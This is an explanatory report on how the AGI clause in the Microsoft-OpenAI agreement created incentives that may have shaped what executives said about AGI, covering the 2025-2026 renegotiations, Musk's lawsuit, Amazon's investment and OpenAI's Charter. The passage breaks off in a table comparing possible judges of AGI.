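According to the summary that Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) both published, OpenAI could still declare AGI under the new agreement, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Neither the panel nor Microsoft could start the process. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

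| What Microsoft had | How long it lasted | After verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| IP rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Continued, and covered new models "with appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive right for its Azure cloud to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models | Until AGI | Ended |
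| IP rights to research | Until verification or through 2030, whichever came first | Ended |
| Revenue share from OpenAI | Until verification | Ended |

The effect of the AGI trigger depended largely on the distinction between research and models. The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. It included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. It did not include a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers it learns in training), or the code for running and fine-tuning it, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of those.

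After a verified declaration, Microsoft would therefore still have had access to every model that OpenAI sold. It would have lost access to OpenAI's methods for making them and to any system that OpenAI kept to itself. That loss could have been serious if OpenAI had used its most capable system internally, for example to design the next one, and released only weaker versions.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. This freedom was behind its talk of superintelligence that autumn. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, its models would still be subject to "compute thresholds", apparently limits on the computing power used to train them. These thresholds were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have restricted Microsoft at first.

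The blog post's summary tied these terms to slightly different events. The revenue share and the research rights depended on the panel's verification, the compute thresholds on OpenAI's declaration, and the exclusivity simply on "AGI". If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed, on a literal reading Microsoft would have kept the revenue share and escaped the compute thresholds. The full contract may well be more precise than this summary.

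### What a verified declaration would have been worth

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and a verified declaration of AGI would end those payments. If OpenAI's revenue were $30 billion a year, a round figure for illustration, the declaration would save it $6 billion a year. GeekWire puts OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, up from $2 billion in 2023.

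If the panel verified AGI at the end of 2026 instead of the end of 2028, OpenAI would also avoid two more years of payments, worth $12 billion, or twice that if its revenue were twice as high. The published terms gave no other end date for the revenue share, so they appeared to require OpenAI to keep paying until the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. On sales of $5 billion a year, that would be $1 billion. If both companies' payments had stopped at AGI, OpenAI would have been better off by $5 billion a year instead of $6 billion.

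Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI reduced what it stood to lose. If OpenAI kept an extra $6 billion a year, Microsoft's share of that would be worth roughly $1.6 billion before tax, so Microsoft would still lose about $4.4 billion a year.

Field (2025), in *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, wrote that the deal left OpenAI under "an entirely new level of pressure" to achieve AGI. Each year without a verified declaration would cost OpenAI billions, which may explain the pressure. The deal also made that money harder to get, because OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone whether the company had achieved AGI.

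### 2026: the companies confirm the clause, then drop it

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, which planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their agreement still stood. They said that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. The revenue share also stayed the same, and it covered money that OpenAI made through other cloud providers.

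Two months later the clause was gone. The reported cause was a dispute over cloud computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, explains that OpenAI planned to offer AI products on Amazon's cloud and that Microsoft feared this would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes personally over a few weeks. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on April 27:

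- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

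The phrase about technology progress ended AGI's role in the payments. Willison read it as the end of the AGI clause, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The revenue share would no longer end if AGI was reached or run past 2030 if it wasn't. OpenAI's April announcement did not mention Microsoft's rights to research.

The companies did not publish the size of the cap. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) attributes the $38 billion figure to a person with knowledge of the arrangement. The Information estimates that OpenAI might otherwise have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030, so the cap could save it $97 billion. At 20% of revenue, payments of $135 billion would require total revenue of $675 billion, a very optimistic forecast for a company that took in a little over $20 billion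 in 2025. OpenAI reaches the cap once its revenue under the deal totals $190 billion.

OpenAI had given up the chance to stop paying once it reached AGI, in exchange for a limit on its payments whether or not AGI came. The value of this trade depends on how fast OpenAI grows and how soon the panel would have verified AGI. Suppose its revenue was $30 billion in the first year, $60 billion in the second and $100 billion in the third. It would pay Microsoft $6 billion, $12 billion and $20 billion, and reach the cap at the end of the third year. It would have paid the same amount by then under the old terms, unless the panel had verified AGI sooner, so only early verification would have made those terms better for OpenAI. If revenue stayed at $30 billion, OpenAI would pay $30 billion over five years, and the cap would save it nothing.

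### Who gained from a declaration?

| Terms in force | Who could settle that AGI had arrived | Effect of a declaration on OpenAI | Effect of a declaration on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Keeps AGI outside the licence and other commercial terms | Loses access to AGI, keeps earlier technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft free to sue; Microsoft had to approve a claim of sufficient AGI | Keeps its newest technology for itself | Loses access to the newest technology and may not build AGI itself |
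| October 2025, confirmed in February 2026 | OpenAI declares, the expert panel verifies | Stops paying the revenue share ($6 billion a year in the example), keeps its research secret and can sell its API on any cloud | Loses the revenue share, exclusivity and research IP; keeps models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, since no payment or licence depends on it | None | None |

Until April 2026, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying or denying it, so Altman had a financial reason to play AGI up and Nadella had one to play it down. These incentives alone don't establish how the companies spoke about AGI while the clause was in force.

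Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft's access to the technology behind its AI products with a single vote declaring AGI. After that, Microsoft would have lost income and access to some secrets if a declaration had been verified, but it could still have sold OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI was weaker than the table suggests, because it needed Microsoft's goodwill. In 2025 it could not restructure without Microsoft's consent, and declaring AGI that summer might have won it control of its newest models but lost it the SoftBank money. Microsoft also had reason not to push OpenAI too hard, because it had an interest in keeping such a large customer solvent. Foley reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion.

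## Did the contract shape what OpenAI and Microsoft said about AGI?

If the AGI clause influenced how executives talked, we would expect Microsoft's leaders to have doubted AGI in public and OpenAI's to have announced it as early as they could. Nadella did express doubt, in terms that suited Microsoft. Altman often said AGI was near, but he also kept disparaging the term on which OpenAI's contractual rights depended.

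### Nadella's growth test

Nadella appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 (Patel, *Satya Nadella*). Patel noted that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would be about ten times as large in four years at its current growth rate, and asked what the company would do with so much intelligence. Nadella replied that people were getting ahead of themselves with "all this AGI hype" and should look for economic growth first. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. Benchmark hacking means tuning a system to do well on a test without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. He thought the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year.

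Nadella was vague about the figure, mentioning 10%, 7% and, for rich countries after inflation, 5% in the same answer. He also said that rich countries' growth of about 2% is zero after inflation, although economists normally quote that figure already adjusted for inflation. Even 5% would be more than double the usual rate.

This is a much harder test than the one in the contract. Patel put the world economy at about $100 trillion, so growth of 10% would add $10 trillion in a year. The contract's profit test came to about $100 billion in total. Even if earned in a single year, that would equal only 0.1% of the world economy, so OpenAI could have passed the test without economists noticing anything unusual.

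Growth would also lag behind the technology. If AGI arrived tomorrow and raised world growth by one percentage point each year from 3%, growth would take seven years to reach 10%. If the contract had used Nadella's test to decide whether AGI had arrived, Microsoft would have kept its access to OpenAI's newest models for those seven years.

The test also favoured Microsoft because OpenAI's board could declare AGI by a vote but could not bring about 10% growth that way. Nadella said "us", meaning the industry, but OpenAI was the only company whose claim to have reached AGI could make Microsoft lose its licence. He was speaking two months after OpenAI had announced the restructuring that Microsoft had the power to block.

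The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* points to an interest beyond the contract. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grows when companies in every industry adopt AI, and Nadella told Patel that those companies would be the big winners, not technology firms. He also doubted that one model would win the whole market, because business customers insist on several suppliers and free open-source models would limit what the owners of closed ones could charge. These predictions are better for a company that rents out computers to run anybody's models than for one like OpenAI that sells its own.

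The remark would have been almost no use in court, though. The contract had its own definition of AGI, and a judge would have had no reason to replace it with a growth rate Nadella mentioned on a podcast. At most, the remark could have helped him by making the public less inclined to believe OpenAI if it announced AGI.

### Did Nadella believe it?

Microsoft's spending matched what Nadella said. Patel pressed him on why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on data centres and not $800 billion if AI might raise world growth to 10%. Nadella answered that supply had to keep some relation to demand, and that he watched how much customers paid to use the models. He expected the industry to build too much and said he was "thrilled" to be leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028, when prices would have fallen. Someone who privately expected AGI within two or three years probably wouldn't plan to wait for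 computing power to get cheaper.

Nadella's bet may have been a poor one. According to 龙, Altman said in July 2026 that the industry's revenue had grown faster than anyone expected, and that OpenAI's worries in early 2025 about paying for its computing now sounded absurd. But even if Nadella's forecast was wrong, it could still have been sincere, since he backed it with Microsoft's budget.

Nadella had also been unsure about OpenAI before there was any clause. TechCentral.ie quotes an email from Musk's lawsuit in which he complained, "I can't tell what research they are doing," and added that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Microsoft turned OpenAI away at that time and first invested a year and a half later. The contract cannot have caused Nadella's doubts, though they were about OpenAI's value to Microsoft, which is not quite the same as doubting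 AGI.

At the end of the interview, Patel asked whether a system would ever automate all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definitions, because cognitive labour "is not a static thing". If an AI agent sorts his email, he said, he can spend his time on the three drafts that really need him. Patel asked whether AI would take over that task too. Nadella said it might, but by then there would be a third task. Patel compared people to horses, which still have their uses but no longer fill the streets. Nadella replied that people have valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years.

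Nadella's answer would put AGI out of reach by definition. If new work for people always replaces the work that machines take over, no system will ever do all the work, however capable it becomes. That belief would have been convenient for Microsoft in 2025, but it is also an old view about technology and jobs, and many people with no connection to the contract hold it.

Nadella's later statements are better evidence, because Microsoft had less and less to lose. From October 2025, it would have kept access to OpenAI's models even after a verified declaration of AGI. When Nadella returned to Patel's podcast the following month, he was no more willing than before to bet on a single breakthrough. He argued against designing data centres around one model, since a rival's technical advance could make the investment useless.

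By September 2026 the clause had been gone for five months, and Nadella was still impatient with the industry's talk. "I think we are way too self-obsessed," he said, according to Endicott (2026) in *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*. He thought ordinary people wanted to see some benefit from AI. Endicott doubted that Microsoft's own AI executives were listening, since they kept talking about futures out of science fiction. Earlier that month Nadella had said that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity and stay under human control. Compton (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* that he also wanted businesses to have more control over the models they use, which Microsoft, as a cloud company, has a commercial interest in selling them.

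Nadella changed his tone in November. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) relays an article from The Verge in which he called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is real and will change everything. He applied the term only to the economy, where he thought AI might bring startling changes, and to the politics that would follow.

The contract gave Nadella a financial reason to say what he said about AGI in 2025, but he probably would have said something similar without it. He accepted AGI almost seven months after the clause ended, and much stronger models had come out in the meantime. He was also still judging AI by its effect on the economy, as he had in February 2025, so he seems to have kept his test and changed his estimate of when AI would meet it.

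### A clause that rewarded saying AGI had arrived

The clause gave OpenAI the opposite incentive, because the company stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI. The clause therefore can't explain why anyone at OpenAI would call AGI distant. Altman rarely did, which fits that incentive, but he would have had other reasons to call AGI near, such as recruiting and raising money.

The clause could explain why OpenAI would set a lower bar for AGI. Heath used the phrase "lowers the bar" in his headline on Altman's DealBook remark that AGI would matter much less than people think. The board would look foolish if it declared AGI when the public expected immediate upheaval and saw none, but it could declare AGI whenever it liked if people expected the upheaval to come only later, with superintelligence.

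But the remark would not have helped OpenAI much in court. A system that met the contract's definition ought to matter a great deal, so Microsoft's lawyers could have asked how OpenAI had built one without anybody noticing. Altman could have answered that he expected society's inertia to delay the effects, but he would still have had to defend the remark.

Sam Altman's complaints about the term "AGI" would have weakened OpenAI's position under the contract. He called the term "sloppy" in January 2025 and "not a super useful term" that August, when OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own authority. If the board had done so that autumn, it would have been asked how it could be sure that OpenAI had reached something its own chief executive considered undefined. An executive who was thinking mainly of the contract's AGI clause would have defended the definition as clear.

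### The "Five Levels" paper

The best evidence that the contract affected what OpenAI published is a 2025 WIRED report about an unpublished paper, in which OpenAI researchers graded AI systems on a five-level scale. The version WIRED's reporters saw was dated September 2024 and had already been copy-edited. WIRED's sources said the partnership with Microsoft was one reason OpenAI held the paper back. OpenAI denied this and said the paper was an early attempt that wasn't ready for scientific publication.

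Such a paper might have been awkward for OpenAI. While the board could decide for itself what counted as AGI, a vague definition let it choose when to declare it, and a published scale would have reduced that freedom. If OpenAI had placed its best model on the second of five levels in 2024 and declared AGI a year later, Microsoft could have asked which level the new model had reached and why that level counted as AGI. Publishing might also have alarmed Microsoft by looking like preparation for a declaration.

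If WIRED's sources are right, the clause helped keep the definition of AGI vague, and Altman was complaining about a vagueness that his own company had chosen not to reduce. But the sources were anonymous, and they described the partnership as only one reason for withholding the paper. The paper had been copy-edited, which shows that it was nearly finished but not whether it was good. Altman discussed the five levels with Bloomberg in January 2025, so OpenAI withheld a formal document but not the scale itself.

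### The coding agent, and why nobody declared AGI

In 2025, OpenAI executives discussed claiming that a coding agent amounted to AGI, according to the Wall Street Journal. Software developers hold roughly one in a hundred American jobs. They are well paid, so their share of wages is larger, but still nowhere near "most" of the economy.

A claim that weak makes sense only as a bargaining move. The report is therefore good evidence that the clause affected how OpenAI's executives thought about AGI in private, and that some of them would consider a very low bar for AGI for the sake of the contract. It is poor evidence about their public statements, because they never made the declaration.

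One reason for OpenAI not to announce AGI during its restructuring was that it needed Microsoft's consent for the change. It also faced opposition from nonprofit groups, which, according to Fortune, lobbied state attorneys general to block the restructuring, arguing that OpenAI had drifted from its mission of developing AGI for everyone's benefit. Announcing AGI at that point, on the evidence of a coding tool, would have given these groups a strong argument for keeping the old structure.

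The need for consent might explain Altman's August remark to CNBC. A chief executive who calls AGI a useless term is unlikely to declare soon that his company has achieved it, which may have reassured Microsoft. But people with no stake in the negotiations were saying much the same. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House, had both called AGI "overhyped". Altman could have been responding to the same shift in opinion rather than to the contract.

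### What changed after April 2026?

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause on April 27, 2026. If the clause had been shaping OpenAI's statements about AGI, those statements should have changed around then.

| When | State of the AGI clause | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's board could declare AGI | Altman | AGI is near and will matter less than people think |
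| January 2025 | Same | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI but hasn't built it |
| August 2025 | Same | Altman | "Not a super useful term" |
| Late 2025 | Expert panel had to verify a declaration | Altman | "Okay, fine, we built AGIs" |
| Early 2026 | Same | Altman | "We basically have built AGI", withdrawn within days |
| May 2026 | None | Brockman | OpenAI is 80% of the way |
| July 2026 | None | Altman | AGI is very close |
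| September 1, 2026 | None | Altman | "Irrelevant marketing term" |
| September 3, 2026 | None | Brockman | "Welcome to the AGI era" |

Public statements about AGI did not change abruptly in April 2026. Altman made his boldest claims a few months earlier, after the October 2025 deal had let OpenAI restructure and given the decision about AGI to an expert panel. From then on, he no longer needed Microsoft's consent, and a casual remark could not trigger anything by itself. This is consistent with him having been more careful during the negotiations. But it is far from conclusive, because in January 2025, when the negotiations were already under way, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

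*Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, an item in The Verge, quotes Altman as saying in an early 2026 Forbes profile that OpenAI had basically built AGI "or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that reaching AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Under the contract at the time, a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI billions of dollars a year. Microsoft could have cited his clarification to the expert panel as evidence against such a declaration, which suggests that he wasn't trying to secure those savings.

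Brockman gave his figure of 80% at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, days after the clause had ended. According to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, also in The Verge, he said that the models were "smart and capable" but "not fully connected to the world". He no longer had to consider the contract, but he did have to consider the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers had accused OpenAI's board of failing to recognise AGI so that Microsoft could keep its licence, and testimony that AGI had arrived would have helped their case.

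### The Astra briefing

In September 2026 Brockman was much less cautious at the briefing for GPT-6 Astra. Information Age reports that he told reporters that anyone looking back in a couple of years to ask when AGI was created would settle on "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He also said "I think we're there", a remark first published in the Washington Post and quoted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

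Brockman's reminder to reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract shows that he was well aware of the connection. It is the most direct evidence that the clause had made OpenAI's executives careful with the word. It doesn't show that they had been playing AGI down for money, because the old contract gave OpenAI a financial incentive to declare AGI, and the company came closest to doing so after that incentive was gone. The end of the clause removed the risk that a careless sentence would start a dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder outside its own foundation. Siegler makes a similar point about marketing, that Brockman could use the word to sell a product without losing anything once the clause was gone.

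Altman had dismissed the term "AGI" two days before the briefing. He had done so while OpenAI's board could declare AGI and again when nothing in the contract depended on it, so he evidently didn't need the clause as a reason. He wasn't playing down the technology either. "These models are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities," he said that week in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). The contract also can't explain why he and Brockman differed, because both worked for the same company under the same terms.

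The newsletter Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the end of the clause and the "AGI era", but doesn't infer a motive from the sequence. That caution is right, because several other things happened in those 129 days. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has good reason to tell investors that it has reached its founding goal. The trial in which Brockman gave his 80% figure also took place then.

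Above all, OpenAI had a new model, Astra. It scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, up from 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forlini. On AutomationBench, another of the tests OpenAI published at the launch, the score rose from 13.3 to 41.4. Brockman had told Big Technology in early April, before the clause ended, that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". In May he said the models lacked a full connection to the world, and in September he connected the AGI era most closely with Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does. He may simply have thought OpenAI had built the missing part.

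Separating the contract's effect from the model's would require seeing one change without the other. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the clause was still in force. At the launch briefing Altman called the model a significant step along the path to AGI, but didn't say it was AGI. GPT-5 went on to disappoint people, so he might have had no grounds for a bolder claim even without the clause. Between May and July 2026, after the clause had ended but before Astra was released, OpenAI's leaders said AGI was close but not here. This suggests that ending the clause was not enough to make them claim AGI. It doesn't show whether ending it was necessary, because OpenAI never released a model as strong as Astra while a declaration could still have affected its payments to Microsoft.

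## Can a company with money at stake judge whether it has reached AGI?

Until October 2025, only OpenAI's own board could decide that the company had reached AGI. Elon Musk left that board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI. In *Complaint*, the filing that began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk (2024) argued that the company's GPT-4 model was already AGI. He thought the board would never declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, and wrote that it had "every reason to delay ever making a finding" to that effect.

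### Musk's argument

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft seems to create the opposite incentive, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. Musk reached his conclusion in five steps:

1. Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's technology short of AGI.
2. OpenAI's board decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI.
3. Microsoft stood to lose a great deal of money if the board decided that it had.
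4. Altman and Microsoft had picked the board's new members in November 2023.
5. The board would therefore keep putting off the decision, whatever OpenAI built.

The first three steps are sound, but the conclusion also requires the fourth. A board that cared only about OpenAI's interests would have been tempted to declare AGI too early, so Musk's argument depends on the board putting Microsoft's interests first.

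He found his evidence in the events of November 2023. The board, most of whose members had no financial stake in the company, fired Altman on November 17. Microsoft had by then paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised that year, and OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. Nadella offered Altman and Brockman a new laboratory at Microsoft and said any OpenAI employee could join them at the same salary. Altman returned four days after he was fired, on condition that three of the directors resign. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat on the board.

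These events show that Microsoft could badly hurt OpenAI, but not that it could tell the new board what to conclude about AGI. Musk himself quoted a description of the new directors as "big fans of Altman", and Altman's company and Microsoft had opposite interests in that conclusion.

Musk could still have been right about the outcome for a different reason. If Microsoft had yet to pay $7 billion of the $10 billion, a board that declared AGI would have kept the next model from Microsoft, but it might have had to replace that money and find new data centres while fighting Microsoft in court. Even directors with no loyalty to Microsoft could have decided to wait because of those risks.

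The events of 2025 fit this explanation better than Musk's. In May, Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) described OpenAI as "fast becoming a fully for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft". But OpenAI's executives were discussing that year whether to declare AGI to put pressure on Microsoft, which would have been an empty threat if Microsoft had controlled the board. Microsoft also spent nearly a year negotiating a deal that weakened the AGI clause, which it would hardly have needed to do if it already controlled the decision.

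### Was there anything to delay?

Musk also had to show that OpenAI had built AGI, because otherwise the board would have had nothing to delay. He cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for advanced sommeliers. His better evidence came from Microsoft's own researchers, who wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early but incomplete version of AGI. Microsoft had nothing to gain from that statement and might have lost its licence to GPT-4 if OpenAI's board had agreed.

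But an incomplete version of AGI isn't yet AGI. Musk's own wording also fell short of the contract's definition, which required a "highly autonomous" system that outperformed people at *most* economically valuable work. He wrote that GPT-4 was better than people at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". GPT-4 could pass the bar exam, but it could not have run a law office unsupervised.

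Musk had an interest in the answer too. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence, and to order OpenAI to keep making its research and technology public. His own company, xAI, would have been free to use whatever OpenAI published.

Siegler, in *It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is*, thought this was "not the worst argument". He pointed out that OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk were all too biased to be trusted with the question, which left a jury that would probably know very little about the technology. Siegler quotes Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, who doubted that the case would get that far. Quinn thought Musk had a compelling case that OpenAI had abandoned its roots but no right to sue, because only a nonprofit's members, its directors or state regulators can bring this kind of challenge. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024,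 a day before a judge was due to rule on whether to dismiss it, and sued again in federal court that August.

### What came out at the trial

The second lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. By then the dispute was mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business, but several witnesses talked about AGI.

Musk testified that the founders had discussed adding a for-profit arm that would have limited profits and cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Adopting that plan would have made the conflict of interest much worse, because everyone who worked for the business or had invested in it would have had a reason to deny that AGI had arrived, to keep the business from closing. Altman testified that the founders believed no single person should control AGI, and that this was a reason for refusing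 Musk control of the for-profit (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

In 2024 Musk alleged that OpenAI's board had fired Altman partly because the company had made a breakthrough in AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a board member at the time of the firing, gave a different account. According to Piedmont Exedra, he had written a report for other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing AGI safely. These accusations concerned Altman's conduct and did not depend on how close AGI was. Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman a few days after the firing because he feared that the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

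Nadella's testimony partly supported Musk's claim about Microsoft's influence. While OpenAI was choosing new directors in 2023, Nadella objected to two candidates: Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, that he objected to the two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored him (GeekWire). So Microsoft helped shape the board, but nothing in this testimony suggests that anyone discussed AGI with the candidates.

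Under cross-examination, Nadella also acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at OpenAI's nonprofit before March 2026. The nonprofit's board was supposed to decide whether AGI had arrived. If the nonprofit had no staff of its own, the board would have had to rely on technical advice from the company whose technology it was judging.

The trial ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether GPT-4 was AGI. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared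 to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

### Amazon's $35 billion

The AGI clause was still in force when OpenAI signed another contract that may have depended on AGI. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American stock-market regulator, Amazon could buy the $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but had to buy all of them if OpenAI listed on an American stock market or met "specified milestones". The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

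Shortly before the signing, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. The companies were still negotiating then, according to the Reuters story reproduced in LexisNexis' *Amazon’s $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI milestone*, so they could have dropped an AGI milestone from the final version.

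The contract, which Amazon published as *Equity Commitment* (2026), refers to a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the companies blacked out the definition. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to pay. The published text doesn't mention AGI or show who would decide whether the event had happened.

On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark ruled out only deals like Microsoft's, in which a partner's rights end at AGI. GeekWire took it as a signal that the milestone wasn't AGI, but Altman could truthfully have said the same thing if reaching AGI obliged Amazon to pay OpenAI $35 billion, because that deal wouldn't stop at AGI.

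If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had a strong reason to announce that it had reached it. Amazon would have paid OpenAI, within days, almost six times what OpenAI would have saved in a year by ending its payments to Microsoft, even if that saving was $6 billion. But a stock-market listing would have triggered the same payment, and OpenAI was planning to list, so AGI would only have brought the money sooner.

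Amazon paid without waiting for either event. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), still listed the $35 billion as a commitment. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon disclosed on July 31 that it had paid $13.7 billion of it in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion since the end of June, but gave no reason. OpenAI had not yet gone public. A milestone would normally have forced Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so paying in two parts suggests that Amazon chose to pay.

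张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had met neither condition, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. The Financial Times described the milestone as a major technical breakthrough in AI, which could mean AGI or something narrower. Amazon also had an ordinary reason to pay voluntarily, because the contract let it buy the shares at the same price as in its first $15 billion investment.

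Amazon's money can't explain much of what OpenAI's leaders said about AGI. While the $35 billion was outstanding, Brockman put OpenAI at 80% of the way to AGI and Altman called it very close, but neither announced that OpenAI had reached it. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, about five weeks after Amazon disclosed the last payment.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made another commitment that depends on AGI in its 2018 Charter, more than a year before Microsoft first invested in the company. It promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years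 only as an example of what might trigger the promise.

Suppose Altman said in a late 2026 interview that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI and present their company as the more careful one, would probably build AGI by 2028. That would come very close to the Charter's example of a trigger. Employees, journalists and state attorneys general could ask why OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic. An OpenAI executive who wants to avoid that question can't say that a safety-minded rival is close to AGI.

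But OpenAI could avoid keeping the promise in several ways. Suppose its leaders privately gave Anthropic a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years and themselves a 70% chance. Anthropic would pass the better-than-even test, but OpenAI could argue that OpenAI was likely to get there first, so Anthropic was not coming close "before we do". OpenAI could also deny that Anthropic was safety-conscious, or call AGI too vague for anyone to say who was close to it. If OpenAI announced that it had already built AGI, the promise would no longer apply, because no rival could get there first.

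So the promise gives OpenAI a reason to play down its rivals' progress but not its own. Altman's statements fit this. When he called AGI close in July and August 2026, he was talking about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and an internal system. But this is weak evidence that the promise affected him, since few chief executives tell interviewers that a competitor is about to win.

The Charter sets no end date for the promise, and OpenAI wrote that the document would guide it throughout the development of AGI. But the promise would be very hard to enforce, because it names no rival and leaves every detail to agreements that OpenAI would have to negotiate later. If Quinn was right about Musk, a competitor who wanted to hold OpenAI to its mission in court would face the same problem he did, and would have to persuade a state regulator to act instead.

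Keeping the promise would also cost OpenAI far more now than in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with almost no products. It has since agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $100 billion from Amazon, and to pay for them it has to sell products that compete with Anthropic's and Google's. Shareholders who invested $50 billion, or who bought shares after a listing, would be unlikely to accept OpenAI helping a competitor. OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition, and if one did, it would probably look hard for a reason not to announce it.

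### Who else could decide?

| Possible judge | What it knows | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | What OpenAI's executives tell it | Control of the newest models, at the risk of losing Microsoft's money and computers |
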